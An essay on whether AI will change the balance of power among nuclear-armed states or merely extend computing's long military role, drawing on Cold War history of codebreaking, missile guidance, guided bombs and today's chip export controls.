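# Whether AI changes the balance of global power or extends the military logic of computing chips

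## The two claims and what would count as a shift in power

The balance of power is the distribution of states' ability to defend themselves and coerce others. A great power is a state strong enough that others must take it into account worldwide, and the main ones today are the United States and China. Both want to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and a lead depends heavily on compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. A country's compute depends on the number and quality of its chips.

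People disagree about whether any of this will change who can threaten whom. Amer Alnajar, reviewing the essay collection *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), describes the choice as whether AI will repeat the geopolitical pattern set by steam power, steel and nuclear weapons, or "tear it up". The view that AI will tear it up is the shift claim, which holds that AI will change which great powers can coerce or defeat which. The continuity claim is that AI is the latest in a line of military uses of computing going back to the 1940s and leaves the old logic of power in place.

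*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the leading US AI company OpenAI, opens with a version of the shift claim, that AI "will reshape international security and the balance of power among nations". The paper hedges a good deal after that, and OpenAI has an interest in governments believing the claim. On the other side, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that war is too competitive for intelligence alone to win it. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses a fair share of the time, and every successful weapon attracts countermeasures. Weisiger still expects advanced AI to bring real military benefits. Both sides therefore agree that AI will make armies better, but they disagree about what a better army can get from a rival great power.

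Neither claim can be tested unless we say in advance what would disprove it, because almost any new weapon changes the balance a little and almost any change has some precedent. The shift claim is false if AI matures, armed forces adopt it, and every great power can still refuse the demands it could refuse before. The continuity claim is false if a rival's AI forces a great power to give way on something vital or eliminates its means of retaliation.

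"AI" also covers very different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most cognitive tasks; Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all such tasks. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, deliberately uses one word for everything from current models to superintelligence, because people have attached revolutionary claims to all of it. His argument therefore depends little on forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive. But he also has to make claims about machines nobody can yet describe, so he considers what even they could not do, such as predict a coin toss that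 a general makes in private.

### Ranking, coercing and disarming

Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear reply. States get it by making their weapons hard to find or destroy, for instance by putting them on submarines or road-mobile launchers. Before nuclear weapons, as Fearon explains, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemy's, and so on its population, economy and allies. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, with a minuscule economy. Such a country would once have been at the mercy of any determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade and has so far been unable to make North Korea give up its weapons programme.

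So a state can be far stronger than another and gain very little from that advantage. "A shift in power" therefore needs a test, and there are at least three candidates.

The loosest test of a shift in power is a change in ranking, where one great power overtakes another in output, military spending or some other measure of size. A stricter test is coercion, where one state becomes able to make another do what it could previously refuse. The strictest is disarmament, where one state could destroy or disable the other's nuclear forces before the other could use them.

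AI could move a state ahead of its rival in the ranking of powers without enabling it to disarm that rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. State A begins with an economy four-fifths the size of State B's. AI lifts A's growth to 10 per cent a year, while B's stays at 3 per cent. After ten years A's economy is about one and a half times the size of B's, and if both spend the same share of it on arms, so is A's military budget. But B keeps four missile submarines at sea, each able to destroy a dozen cities. AI has also improved A's sensors, which makes the submarines much less safe than they were, and A now has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking any one of them. If the four hunts are independent, the chance of sinking all four is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent. A leader who ordered the attack would be accepting about a one-in-three risk of losing a dozen cities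 or more.

Those numbers do not settle whether A could coerce B, which is the subject of most of the serious disagreement. For Fearon, the answer depends on which side is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and so partly on how much each cares about the issue. The test must therefore specify what is at stake. Fearon allows that better targeting could help an army seize territory in some places, and gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling US forces in the region. He would see such an advantage as nothing very new in the history of military technology, though to people in Taiwan it would look like a shift in power. The argument about great powers is mostly about the harder case, in which the threatened state believes that its survival, or something close to it, is at stake.

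Disarming a rival does not guarantee the ability to coerce it either. Weisiger points out that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would bring victory in everyday disputes.

A shift in power may be hard to see, so a government might act on one that has not happened or miss one that has. A rival can count aircraft and missiles but not AI, and Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about AI's effect on the balance. Statisticians publish economic rankings, but coercive power becomes visible mainly in crises, and no one can run a realistic trial of a disarming strike.

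### Three premises

The shift claim, taken seriously, is a chain:

1. A state can win a lead in AI and keep it long enough to use it.
2. The lead turns into economic and military strength.
3. Strength of that kind decides contests between nuclear powers.

The argument for a shift in power needs all of these premises, so denying any one of them is enough to defend the continuity claim, and its defenders do not all deny the same one. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, is more worried about the step from technology to strength. In an interview with Pruet and colleagues, he compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast with a wired jaw. Fearon, who objects to the idea that strength decides nuclear contests, concedes the most. In his view, a country could get massive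 economic growth from AGI and still have no meaningful advantage in taking territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

A chain of premises like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If the three premises were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only about 34 per cent. That figure deserves little weight, though, because the premises are not independent. A sudden jump to superintelligence would make all of them more likely, so 34 per cent is too low for anyone who expects such a jump.

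The word "lead" also has to cover leads in both using AI and inventing it, because AI that spreads to every state at once can still favour the states that use it better.

### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a US research organisation, distinguished these two routes to power in a February 2025 paper. The following month, Mitre (2025) presented them to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The first route is a "wonder weapon", where AGI suddenly gives its owner a decisive capability and the benefit goes to whoever has it first (a first-mover advantage). The second is a "systemic shift" in the instruments of national power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. This shift would work through basic features of military competition, such as whether hiding is easier than finding or whether precision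 beats mass, and being first would matter less. Mitre concludes from the history of military innovation that the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot reply with a cyberattack of its own, though it would still have its missiles. Such a weapon might upset the military balance in an important region, which is one of the effects Mitre expects, but it would not by itself pass the disarmament test. A systemic shift could more easily pass the ranking test, and perhaps in time the coercion test. Fearon considers both routes too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. That is a judgement about policy as much as probability, since a danger too unlikely to justify starting a war can still be worth planning for.

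The two claims may be hard to tell apart in practice. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. Missile submarines might then become easy to find without anyone introducing a surprise weapon. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that few measurements exist of how AI affects the pace of science.

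### How far AI goes

Much of the disagreement over the premises is about how the technology will develop. *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's May 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that AI's geopolitical influence depends on this. Many leaders of AI companies believe that models will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add data and compute. If they are right, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform the entire strategic landscape. Other researchers are more sceptical, and new bottlenecks could slow progress.

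For now, Segal sees a world with two AI powers. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work large groups of AI chips can do together, and China had 15 per cent. Next-rank countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Segal thinks that hope fails, and these countries could never catch up, if advanced models keep needing huge amounts of compute and energy and also begin to improve their successors. The ranking test would pick up this change, but the other two can miss it because the gap between the two leaders and everyone else would widen while nothing changed between the United States and China.

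Segal's argument implies that an American lead in AI may be less of an asset to the US government than national totals suggest. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies understand their systems better than the government does, and they do not always do what it wants. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Claude was supporting US operations in Iran. Segal counts the Chinese Communist Party's established control over China's technology firms as a competitive advantage.

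In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 27 January 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman try to organise the uncertainty that Segal describes. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman previously built AI systems in the US government. They set out eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each. The first is whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive in some areas, weak in others and eventually up against limits. The second is whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, by theft, by training on older chips or by distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate.

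| World | AI's course | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the peak, though perhaps not for good |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief period of US dominance |
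| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable US lead |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, as with 5G mobile networks |

The premise that a lead lasts is strongest in worlds 1, 2 and 6, and it mostly fails in worlds 7 and 8. World 4 is a harder case, because a lead of a few months would matter only if its holder could do something irreversible with it. Governments can also influence which world comes about. US export controls, which restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools, can make catching up harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect China's decision to race to depend partly on how difficult Beijing thinks catching up would be.

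None of their questions concerns nuclear weapons. They write that with superintelligence "even a narrow lead could prove decisive", which may well be true of markets and conventional war. They also say that others could add axes, and Fearon's objection amounts to one, which is whether a state with a secure second strike can still refuse the leader's demands. Adding that question doubles the number of worlds to sixteen. In the half where the answer is yes, the United States could be the sole technological leader and still be unable to dictate terms to China on anything China considers vital.

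## Computing as a source of military strength since the 1940s

The claim that AI extends the military logic of computing chips rests partly on history. Computers have helped armed forces in several different ways since the Second World War, and some mattered much more than others.

### Codes, firing tables and bombs

Computing first added to military strength through codebreaking. The German Enigma machine scrambled each letter through rotating wheels and a plugboard, and its operators changed the settings every day. Three wheels chosen from five, with 26 starting positions each, gave about a million combinations, and the plugboard multiplied that by about 150 trillion. British codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained. Electromechanical machines called bombes then ran through the wheel positions and ruled out those that contradicted the guess. British engineers also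 built Colossus, an electronic machine, to help break the German high command's teleprinter cipher. It read punched tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted statistical patterns in the text.

The decoded messages helped the Allies steer convoys around German submarines. But in February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to its submarines' Enigma machines, and the Allies could not read most of the submarines' messages for ten months.

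Artillery gunners cannot solve differential equations in the field, so an army gives them printed tables that list the right elevation for each range, with corrections for wind, temperature and other conditions. One table might require 3,000 calculated trajectories. According to Martin Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961), a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out a single 60-second trajectory. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army paid for, took 30 seconds. At those rates, a whole table would take one person about 30 working years and ENIAC 25 hours.

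ENIAC's builders finished it too late to produce wartime firing tables. Robert Seidel recounts in *From Mars to Minerva* (1996) that its first job was a calculation for Edward Teller's hydrogen bomb design.

Bomb designers at Los Alamos depended on calculation because they could do few experiments. Radioactive material was so scarce that theory was the only way to check central parts of the design before the first test. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes how the laboratory divided the calculations among teams of people with mechanical calculators, including some scientists' wives. One person added, another divided and another cubed. The teams struggled to keep up as the calculations grew more complex.

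The United States built the atomic bomb with desk calculators and punched-card machines, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, before it had a working electronic computer. The century's largest change in military power therefore needed very little computing by later standards, and the Soviet Union caught up in about four years despite being behind in computers. Hydrogen bombs and compact warheads relied on computers much more.

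### Air defence

The Soviet test led the US Air Force to ask a committee under the physicist George Valley how to stop nuclear-armed bombers. According to a history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, ground radar cannot detect an aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber could fly most of the way at high altitude and then drop under the beam. A ground radar can in principle detect an aircraft flying at 10,000 metres from about 400 kilometres away, but an aircraft at 100 metres from only about 40 kilometres. Covering the same area against low-flying bombers therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many radars, and people with telephones could not have combined so many reports in time.

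The committee proposed to turn each radar's signal into digital code and send it by telephone line to a central computer, which would track the aircraft and direct fighters towards them. Computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot for wanting a machine that could process events as they happened. MIT was already building one, called Whirlwind, but its sponsor was about to abandon it. In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar at Hanscom Field near Boston, and its position appeared on Whirlwind's screen.

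The system that followed, SAGE, had 22 command centres and cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars, according to the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998). Each centre used more than 49,000 vacuum tubes and three megawatts of power. But by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles and the system's value was in doubt, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out.

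SAGE casts doubt on the idea that a lead in computing converts directly into power over a rival. The United States had the best computers in the world, spent heavily on them and solved a problem that industry had thought impossible. The Soviet Union then acquired a weapon that SAGE could not stop, though it may or may not have done so for that reason.

### Chips small enough for a missile

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. The first chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced, so few civilian customers bought them. Designers of missiles and spacecraft wanted them because they cared more about size, weight and power consumption than price. The Computer History Museum's *1962* records that the Minuteman II nuclear missile had become the largest single consumer of chips by 1965, ahead of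 the Apollo moon programme.

Ken Shirriff's *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024) explains that the computer let the missile work out its own position, because it could not rely on radio signals that an enemy might jam. Gyroscopes hold a small platform steady while accelerometers on it measure the missile's acceleration. The computer adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, adds up velocity to get position, compares the result with the planned path and adjusts the engine nozzles.

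The rockets of a Minuteman missile burn for only a few minutes of its 35-minute flight, and the warhead coasts most of the way, so small errors in velocity grow into larger errors in position. An error of 10 centimetres a second when the engines stop becomes nearly 200 metres after half an hour by simple multiplication, and more in practice.

Chips improved the Minuteman missile mainly by shrinking its computer, which according to Shirriff increased the missile's range and accuracy and left room for more functions. They did not make the computer much faster. The transistor computer in the first Minuteman handled one bit at a time and could do at most 12,800 additions a second. The chip-based computer in Minuteman II kept this serial design and the same instruction speed, though it multiplied faster and could divide. Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, could land a warhead within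 200 metres of a target 13,000 kilometres away.

The military was also a good customer for the chip industry. The Minuteman missile and Apollo space programs bought hundreds of thousands of chips and required high reliability, which pushed manufacturers to fix their production problems.

### The Thanh Hoa bridge

Guidance changed conventional bombing even more, and the usual example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. The bridge was about 165 metres long and 17 wide, and carried a railway and a road that supplied the war in the south. On 3 April 1965, according to Walter Boyne's *Breaking the Dragon's Jaw* (2011), US aircraft attacked it with 32 Bullpup missiles, which pilots steered by radio, and 120 bombs of 750 pounds each, but did negligible damage. They came back the next day with 300 more bombs, and the bridge still stood. Over seven years Americans flew 871 sorties (flights by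 single aircraft) against it and lost 11 aircraft.

Circular error probable, a measure of bombing accuracy, is the radius within which half the bombs land. It averaged 420 feet (128 metres) at the start of the Vietnam War, according to an article on guided bombs in Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that accuracy, a bomb aimed at the middle of the bridge has about a 3 per cent chance of hitting it if misses scatter equally in every direction, so 300 bombs yield about ten hits. In combat tests in 1968, the laser-guided version of the 2,000-pound bomb had an average error of 20 feet (six metres), which raises the chance of a hit to about 90 per cent by the same calculation.

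The laser-guided bomb was a simple device. One crew member kept a laser pointed at the target, and a detector in the bomb's nose, divided into quarters, picked up the reflected light. If one quarter received more light than the others, the fins moved to steer the bomb back towards the target. The fins had no intermediate positions, so the bomb zigzagged down. Texas Instruments made the guidance kit mostly from off-the-shelf parts, for bombs the Air Force already had, and each kit cost about $3,000.

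President Johnson halted the bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, so crews did not use the new weapon against the bridge until 1972. *The Tale of Two Bridges*, an official Air Force monograph reposted by the blog Ninjapundit (2013), describes the attacks. On 27 April cloud blocked the lasers, so the crews dropped five television-guided bombs, which closed the bridge to vehicles. Fourteen aircraft returned on 13 May with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones. The attack knocked the western span off its abutment and stopped rail traffic for months, and no aircraft was damaged.

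The contrast between 871 sorties and 14 somewhat overstates the effect of laser guidance. Some of the earlier weapons were also guided, such as the Bullpups, whose warheads were too light. The bombs of 1972 weighed up to 3,000 pounds, four times as much as those of 1965, and the April attack had already weakened the bridge. But Coonts and Tillman, in *First Laser Bombs Bust the Dragon's Jaw*, cite a 1968 survey which found that fighter-bombers with laser-guided bombs could destroy more than twenty times as many targets as the same number with unguided ones.

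The benefit to the United States of breaking the bridge is less clear. North Vietnamese crews began repairs at once, and the Americans flew 13 more missions to keep it closed. According to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *Operation Linebacker I*, the North Vietnamese crossed rivers at night by ferry and movable pontoon bridge instead. The bombing helped defeat that year's invasion of the south, but North Vietnam won the war in 1975 without nuclear weapons or a significant chip industry.

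### The offset strategy and the Soviet response

In the 1970s the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more tanks in Europe than NATO did. The United States had earlier responded by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, but the threat became less believable as the Soviet Union gained the ability to retaliate with its own. Harold Brown, the defence secretary from 1977, and William Perry, who ran Pentagon research, turned to electronics. Their "offset strategy" aimed to make up for smaller numbers with weapons that found and hit their targets much more often.

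In one project, Assault Breaker, an aircraft's radar would pick out columns of tanks moving up far behind the front. A computer on the ground would turn the radar tracks into coordinates, and a missile would fly there and release small munitions, each of which would home in on a different tank. Every step needed compact, fairly fast processors. The Pentagon never fielded the whole system, but a radar aircraft descended from it flew in the 1991 Gulf War. The wider effort also produced stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and satellite navigation.

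The strategy began from nuclear stalemate. Neither side could safely use its most powerful weapons, so an advantage in less powerful ones was worth paying for.

The Soviet Union had tried to keep up in chips since the early 1960s. It built a closed city for microelectronics, Zelenograd, and adopted what the Tufts University historian Chris Miller calls a "copy it" policy in *Chip War* (2022). The KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology illicitly. According to a review of the book by the US Air Force officer Brennan Gallagher (2023), Soviet spies could obtain the most advanced American chips, but Soviet factories could not reproduce the processes used to make them.

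A country that copies a rival's chips stays behind if the rival keeps improving them. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and a copier needs four years to get a stolen design into production. The copier's newest chip will always have a quarter as many transistors as the original maker's, however good the spies are. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who reviewed *Chip War* in 2024, adds a reason that he thinks Miller neglects. The cost of making a chip falls as a factory makes more of them, because its engineers learn from experience. Western firms learned faster because they sold to a huge civilian market. As chipmaking grew more complicated, the Soviets also had to steal or smuggle more machines and materials.

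Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov was chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 until he lost the post in September 1984. That May, he warned in an interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that accurate long-range weapons linked to automated reconnaissance would make conventional forces nearly as effective as nuclear ones. To match these weapons, the Soviet Union would have to compete in electronics, which meant changing an economy that was bad at producing them.

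The Soviet failure in chipmaking was only partial, because the country could make good chips for its highest priorities even though it could not make millions of them cheaply. Flamm points out that US intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet abilities, with the CIA dismissive and the National Security Agency (NSA) more respectful. In the mid-1980s the NSA found devices inside electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow that recorded what people typed. The designs dated from the mid-1970s, and the circuits impressed the NSA's engineers. Declassified CIA reports estimated that the Soviets had obtained enough foreign equipment and materials to meet their military needs, at very high cost. The shortages fell on civilian industry instead.

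### Miller's argument and its critics

Miller argues that the chip industry has shaped the world economy, international politics and the balance of military power. Computing lets an armed force replace mass with accuracy. The United States led in computing from the start and built its forces around that lead, while its main rival fell behind trying to copy it. Miller told Tufts Now in 2022 that the United States "has always relied on its technological advantage to undergird its military power".

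At a 2025 conference covered in Vanderbilt University's *The next great power struggle*, Miller said that no organisation had gained more from increased computing than the US military. He expected control of computing power to shape this century as control of oil shaped the last. In a February 2026 lecture, reported in Jess Regan's *Chips and Chokepoints* (2026), he extended the argument to AI. He said that computing power is the main driver of AI's growth and that the most powerful militaries still regard access to advanced chips as vital.

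The comparison with oil goes too far in one respect, because a tank stops without fuel but still runs with older chips. Miller largely concedes this. In an interview with the economics blog Noahpinion, he says that most of the chips in tanks and missiles are simple, and that lacking any one chip would not halt China's military modernisation. Engineers can design around a missing part, though the result will perform worse, use more power or be less reliable. He thinks advanced chips matter most in a few special functions and in the data centres and networks that support the weapons. This claim is easier to defend than the comparison with oil, but it makes the effect on the balance of power harder to measure.

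A hostile review of the book in Law & Liberty, *Chipperdämmerung*, makes the same point. China can already threaten American ships and bases near its coast with missiles, aircraft and satellites that use chips it makes at home. The reviewer compares chips to railways. France and Germany had about the same length of track in 1870, but Germany knew how to use it to move an army and won the war. The reviewer also objects that Miller leaves out CMOS, the technology that made chips small and energy-efficient. In the 1970s, CMOS gave American fighters a radar that could detect aircraft flying below them, which according to the review shifted the strategic balance decisively. If so, this example supports Miller's thesis rather than the reviewer's.

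On the economics, Flamm finds that Miller gives too little attention to the US government's support for the industry and credits the wrong company for its recovery in the 1990s. He also notes that Miller plays down the effect of export controls on the Soviet Union, even though Miller thinks they could be devastating against China. These criticisms weaken the claim that one country's chip policy was wise and the other's was foolish, but they don't refute the military thesis.

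### Skill and technology in the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, seemed to prove the military value of chips. The coalition used guided bombs on a large scale for the first time, with an average error of about 10 feet, although Air & Space Forces Magazine puts them at only 8 per cent of the munitions dropped. Of 795,000 coalition troops, 240 died in the attack. The most accurate published forecast of coalition deaths was three times the actual number, and most forecasts were more than ten times the actual number.

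The political scientist Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), doubts that technology alone explains the low Coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines fought in 1960s tanks without thermal sights or modern armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had newer ones. At the Army's training centre in California, units with the newest tanks regularly lost to a skilled resident force that simulated older Soviet models. Iraqi incompetence is not enough to explain the low losses either, since earlier armies had fought about as badly and still inflicted losses at no less than ten times the rate. Biddle argues that technology and incompetence magnified each other's effects, because better weapons made each Iraqi mistake far more damaging.

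The best evidence comes from one battle, 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991. An American cavalry regiment came out of a sandstorm onto a Republican Guard brigade and destroyed it. The Iraqis had mistakenly parked their tanks on the surface behind heaps of sand, which stopped no shells and stood out on the flat desert, and their forward observers failed to warn them. Many crews were outside their tanks because weeks of air attack had taught them that staying inside was dangerous.

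The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, rebuilt the battle as a computer simulation, which let them rerun it under different conditions. The real attacking force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| US advantages in the simulation | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
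| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Both, but with a badly spread-out US formation | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

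Thermal sights show why the effects multiply. They let American gunners see more than 1,600 metres further through the sandstorm than the Iraqis could. If the Iraqi tanks had been properly dug in and had come up to fire only when they had a target, the gunners would have lost this advantage, because they would have had nothing to see until they were close.

Biddle's table shows that both skill and technology mattered, although people sometimes cite him as if he had shown that only skill did. With the Iraqi errors unchanged, removing both American advantages raises the losses from 2 to 40, nearly as much as correcting the errors does. Miller is right that the electronics mattered, but they mattered that much because of the opponent the Americans faced. These results also come from a simulation of one battle in open desert, and Biddle warns that simulation is not reality.

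Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may have little effect on the outcome of wars between equally skilled ones. This is a reason to expect a lead in chips to matter less between great powers than the 1991 Gulf War suggested, unless one of them is as badly prepared as Iraq was, which outsiders may not be able to tell before a war starts.

Chinese military planners studied the Gulf War closely. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that they mentioned the quality of personnel but mainly drew lessons about joint operations and a technological revolution in warfare, which was the interpretation American analysts were promoting. So the war influenced the balance of power partly through governments' beliefs about it, which may have been inaccurate.

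### Accuracy and nuclear deterrence

Neither Iraq nor North Vietnam had nuclear weapons, so neither war shows what better computing can do against a nuclear power. The main evidence for that comes from the Cold War itself, when computing affected nuclear forces mainly by improving their accuracy.

A standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys its target as 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target and C is the circular error probable. Suppose a warhead must land within 300 metres of an underground missile silo to destroy it. If C is 1,000 metres, the chance is about 6 per cent. If C is 200 metres, it rises to 79 per cent. Two of these more accurate warheads aimed at each of 100 silos would leave about four intact, if everything worked.

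A city is a much easier target. With an R of 3,000 metres, even the inaccurate missile succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time.

Better guidance helps a side that wants to destroy the other's missiles before launch, but does little for one that only wants to be able to retaliate. The Soviet Union kept its second-strike capability without matching American chips. It built a large stockpile, which peaked at roughly 40,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and put part of the force on submarines and road-mobile launchers. American underwater listening systems tracked many of those submarines, which was probably the closest electronics came to undermining the Soviet deterrent, though no US president acted as if they had succeeded.

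Ogarkov, the Soviet officer who worried most about falling behind in electronics, also did not think that falling behind put his country's nuclear deterrent at risk. In the interview where he warned about conventional weapons, he said that a disarming first strike was becoming less possible because the arsenals had grown so large and varied that the victim would always have enough left for a devastating reply.

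North Korea is a better test than the Soviet Union of whether a country can deter attack without good electronics. Its chip industry is negligible, whereas the Soviet military got many of the chips it needed.

Someone who agrees with Miller could reply that the Soviet Union lost the Cold War anyway, and that its inability to produce modern electronics at scale was one reason its leaders attempted the reforms that got out of control. That is plausible, but falling oil prices, the war in Afghanistan and nationalism in the Soviet republics also contributed to the collapse, and nobody can say how much of it was due to chips. If the argument is right, computing changed the ranking of the great powers through its effect on the economy over decades. It did not allow the United States to disarm the Soviet Union, which broke up with its nuclear arsenal intact.

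The history supports Miller on conventional war and on the long economic contest, but it contains no case in which better chips let one nuclear-armed state force another to give up something vital. By the 1980s the most advanced missiles were already accurate enough to threaten silos, so more accuracy would have made little difference. The unsolved problems were finding all the submarines and mobile launchers at the same time and stopping whatever the first strike missed.

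## Chips as a resource one state can deny another

The claim that AI changes the balance of global power depends on a lead in AI lasting. A government can try to prolong its lead by denying rivals the means to catch up, as the United States did with computers for much of the Cold War and has done with AI chips since 2022.

Refusing to sell a product to a rival hurts the rival only if the product has few suppliers and no quick substitute, and if the seller can trace what it sells. If there are many suppliers, the rival will find another. When the United States cut grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 over the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviets bought Argentine grain. If the seller can't trace its goods, they will reach the rival through a third country.

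### Chokepoints in the supply chain

Nvidia, the US company that leads in AI chips, designs them with specialised software but owns no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the designs onto silicon wafers in dozens of layers, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. South Korean companies make most of the memory that sits beside the processor.

Lithography prints the circuit pattern onto a chip, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine that pattern can be. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

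Older chipmaking machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory can make finer patterns with them by splitting one layer into several exposures, which *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the US think tank CSIS, compares to overlaying stencils. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used this method to make a "7-nanometre" processor that appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. The figure names a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. US rules from 2022 had aimed to hold China at about 14 nanometres. But each extra exposure takes machine time and can be slightly out of line, so the chips are more expensive and a larger share of them fail.

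High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips next to the processor. CSIS puts its speed at 3.35 terabytes a second, against 25 gigabytes a second for ordinary memory. A language model has to read its parameters to produce each word or part of a word, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, HBM can deliver them about 48 times a second, and ordinary memory once every 2.8 seconds, however fast the processor is.

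Nearly all the leading suppliers are in the United States or countries friendly to it.

| Step | Main suppliers | Who could stop the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany and US) | The United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia and AMD (US) | The United States, though Huawei designs its own |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with light sources from Cymer (US) | The Netherlands or the United States |
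| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | The United States and Japan together |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Taiwan |
| HBM (shares in 2023) | SK Hynix 53% and Samsung 38% (South Korea), Micron 9% (US) | South Korea |

The US government can also control chips that no American company designed or made. Under its foreign direct product rule, certain chips made anywhere with US technology need a US licence, and every advanced chip factory uses US technology. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The Biden administration then extended it from Huawei to all of China, as Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the National Security Council, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip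 Bans Aren’t Working*.

AI chips have few suppliers and no quick substitute, but their sales are hard to trace. Nvidia sells millions a year, many through resellers, and a company can rent a chip in another country over the internet.

### The French hydrogen bomb

By the mid-1960s France had atomic bombs and wanted a hydrogen bomb. Its atomic energy agency tried to buy a Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, but the US government refused to license the sale. The refusal was based on a 1964 White House directive, Bundy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294*, against helping France develop nuclear warheads or the means to deliver them.

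France tested a hydrogen bomb anyway, on 24 August 1968. The lack of a faster computer may have slowed the work, but France had bigger problems. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the bomb, and Journé recount in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* that the French authorities did not support thermonuclear research until 1966 and that a tip from a foreign source hastened the test. China had no access to American supercomputers either, yet it went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while France took eight and a half years.

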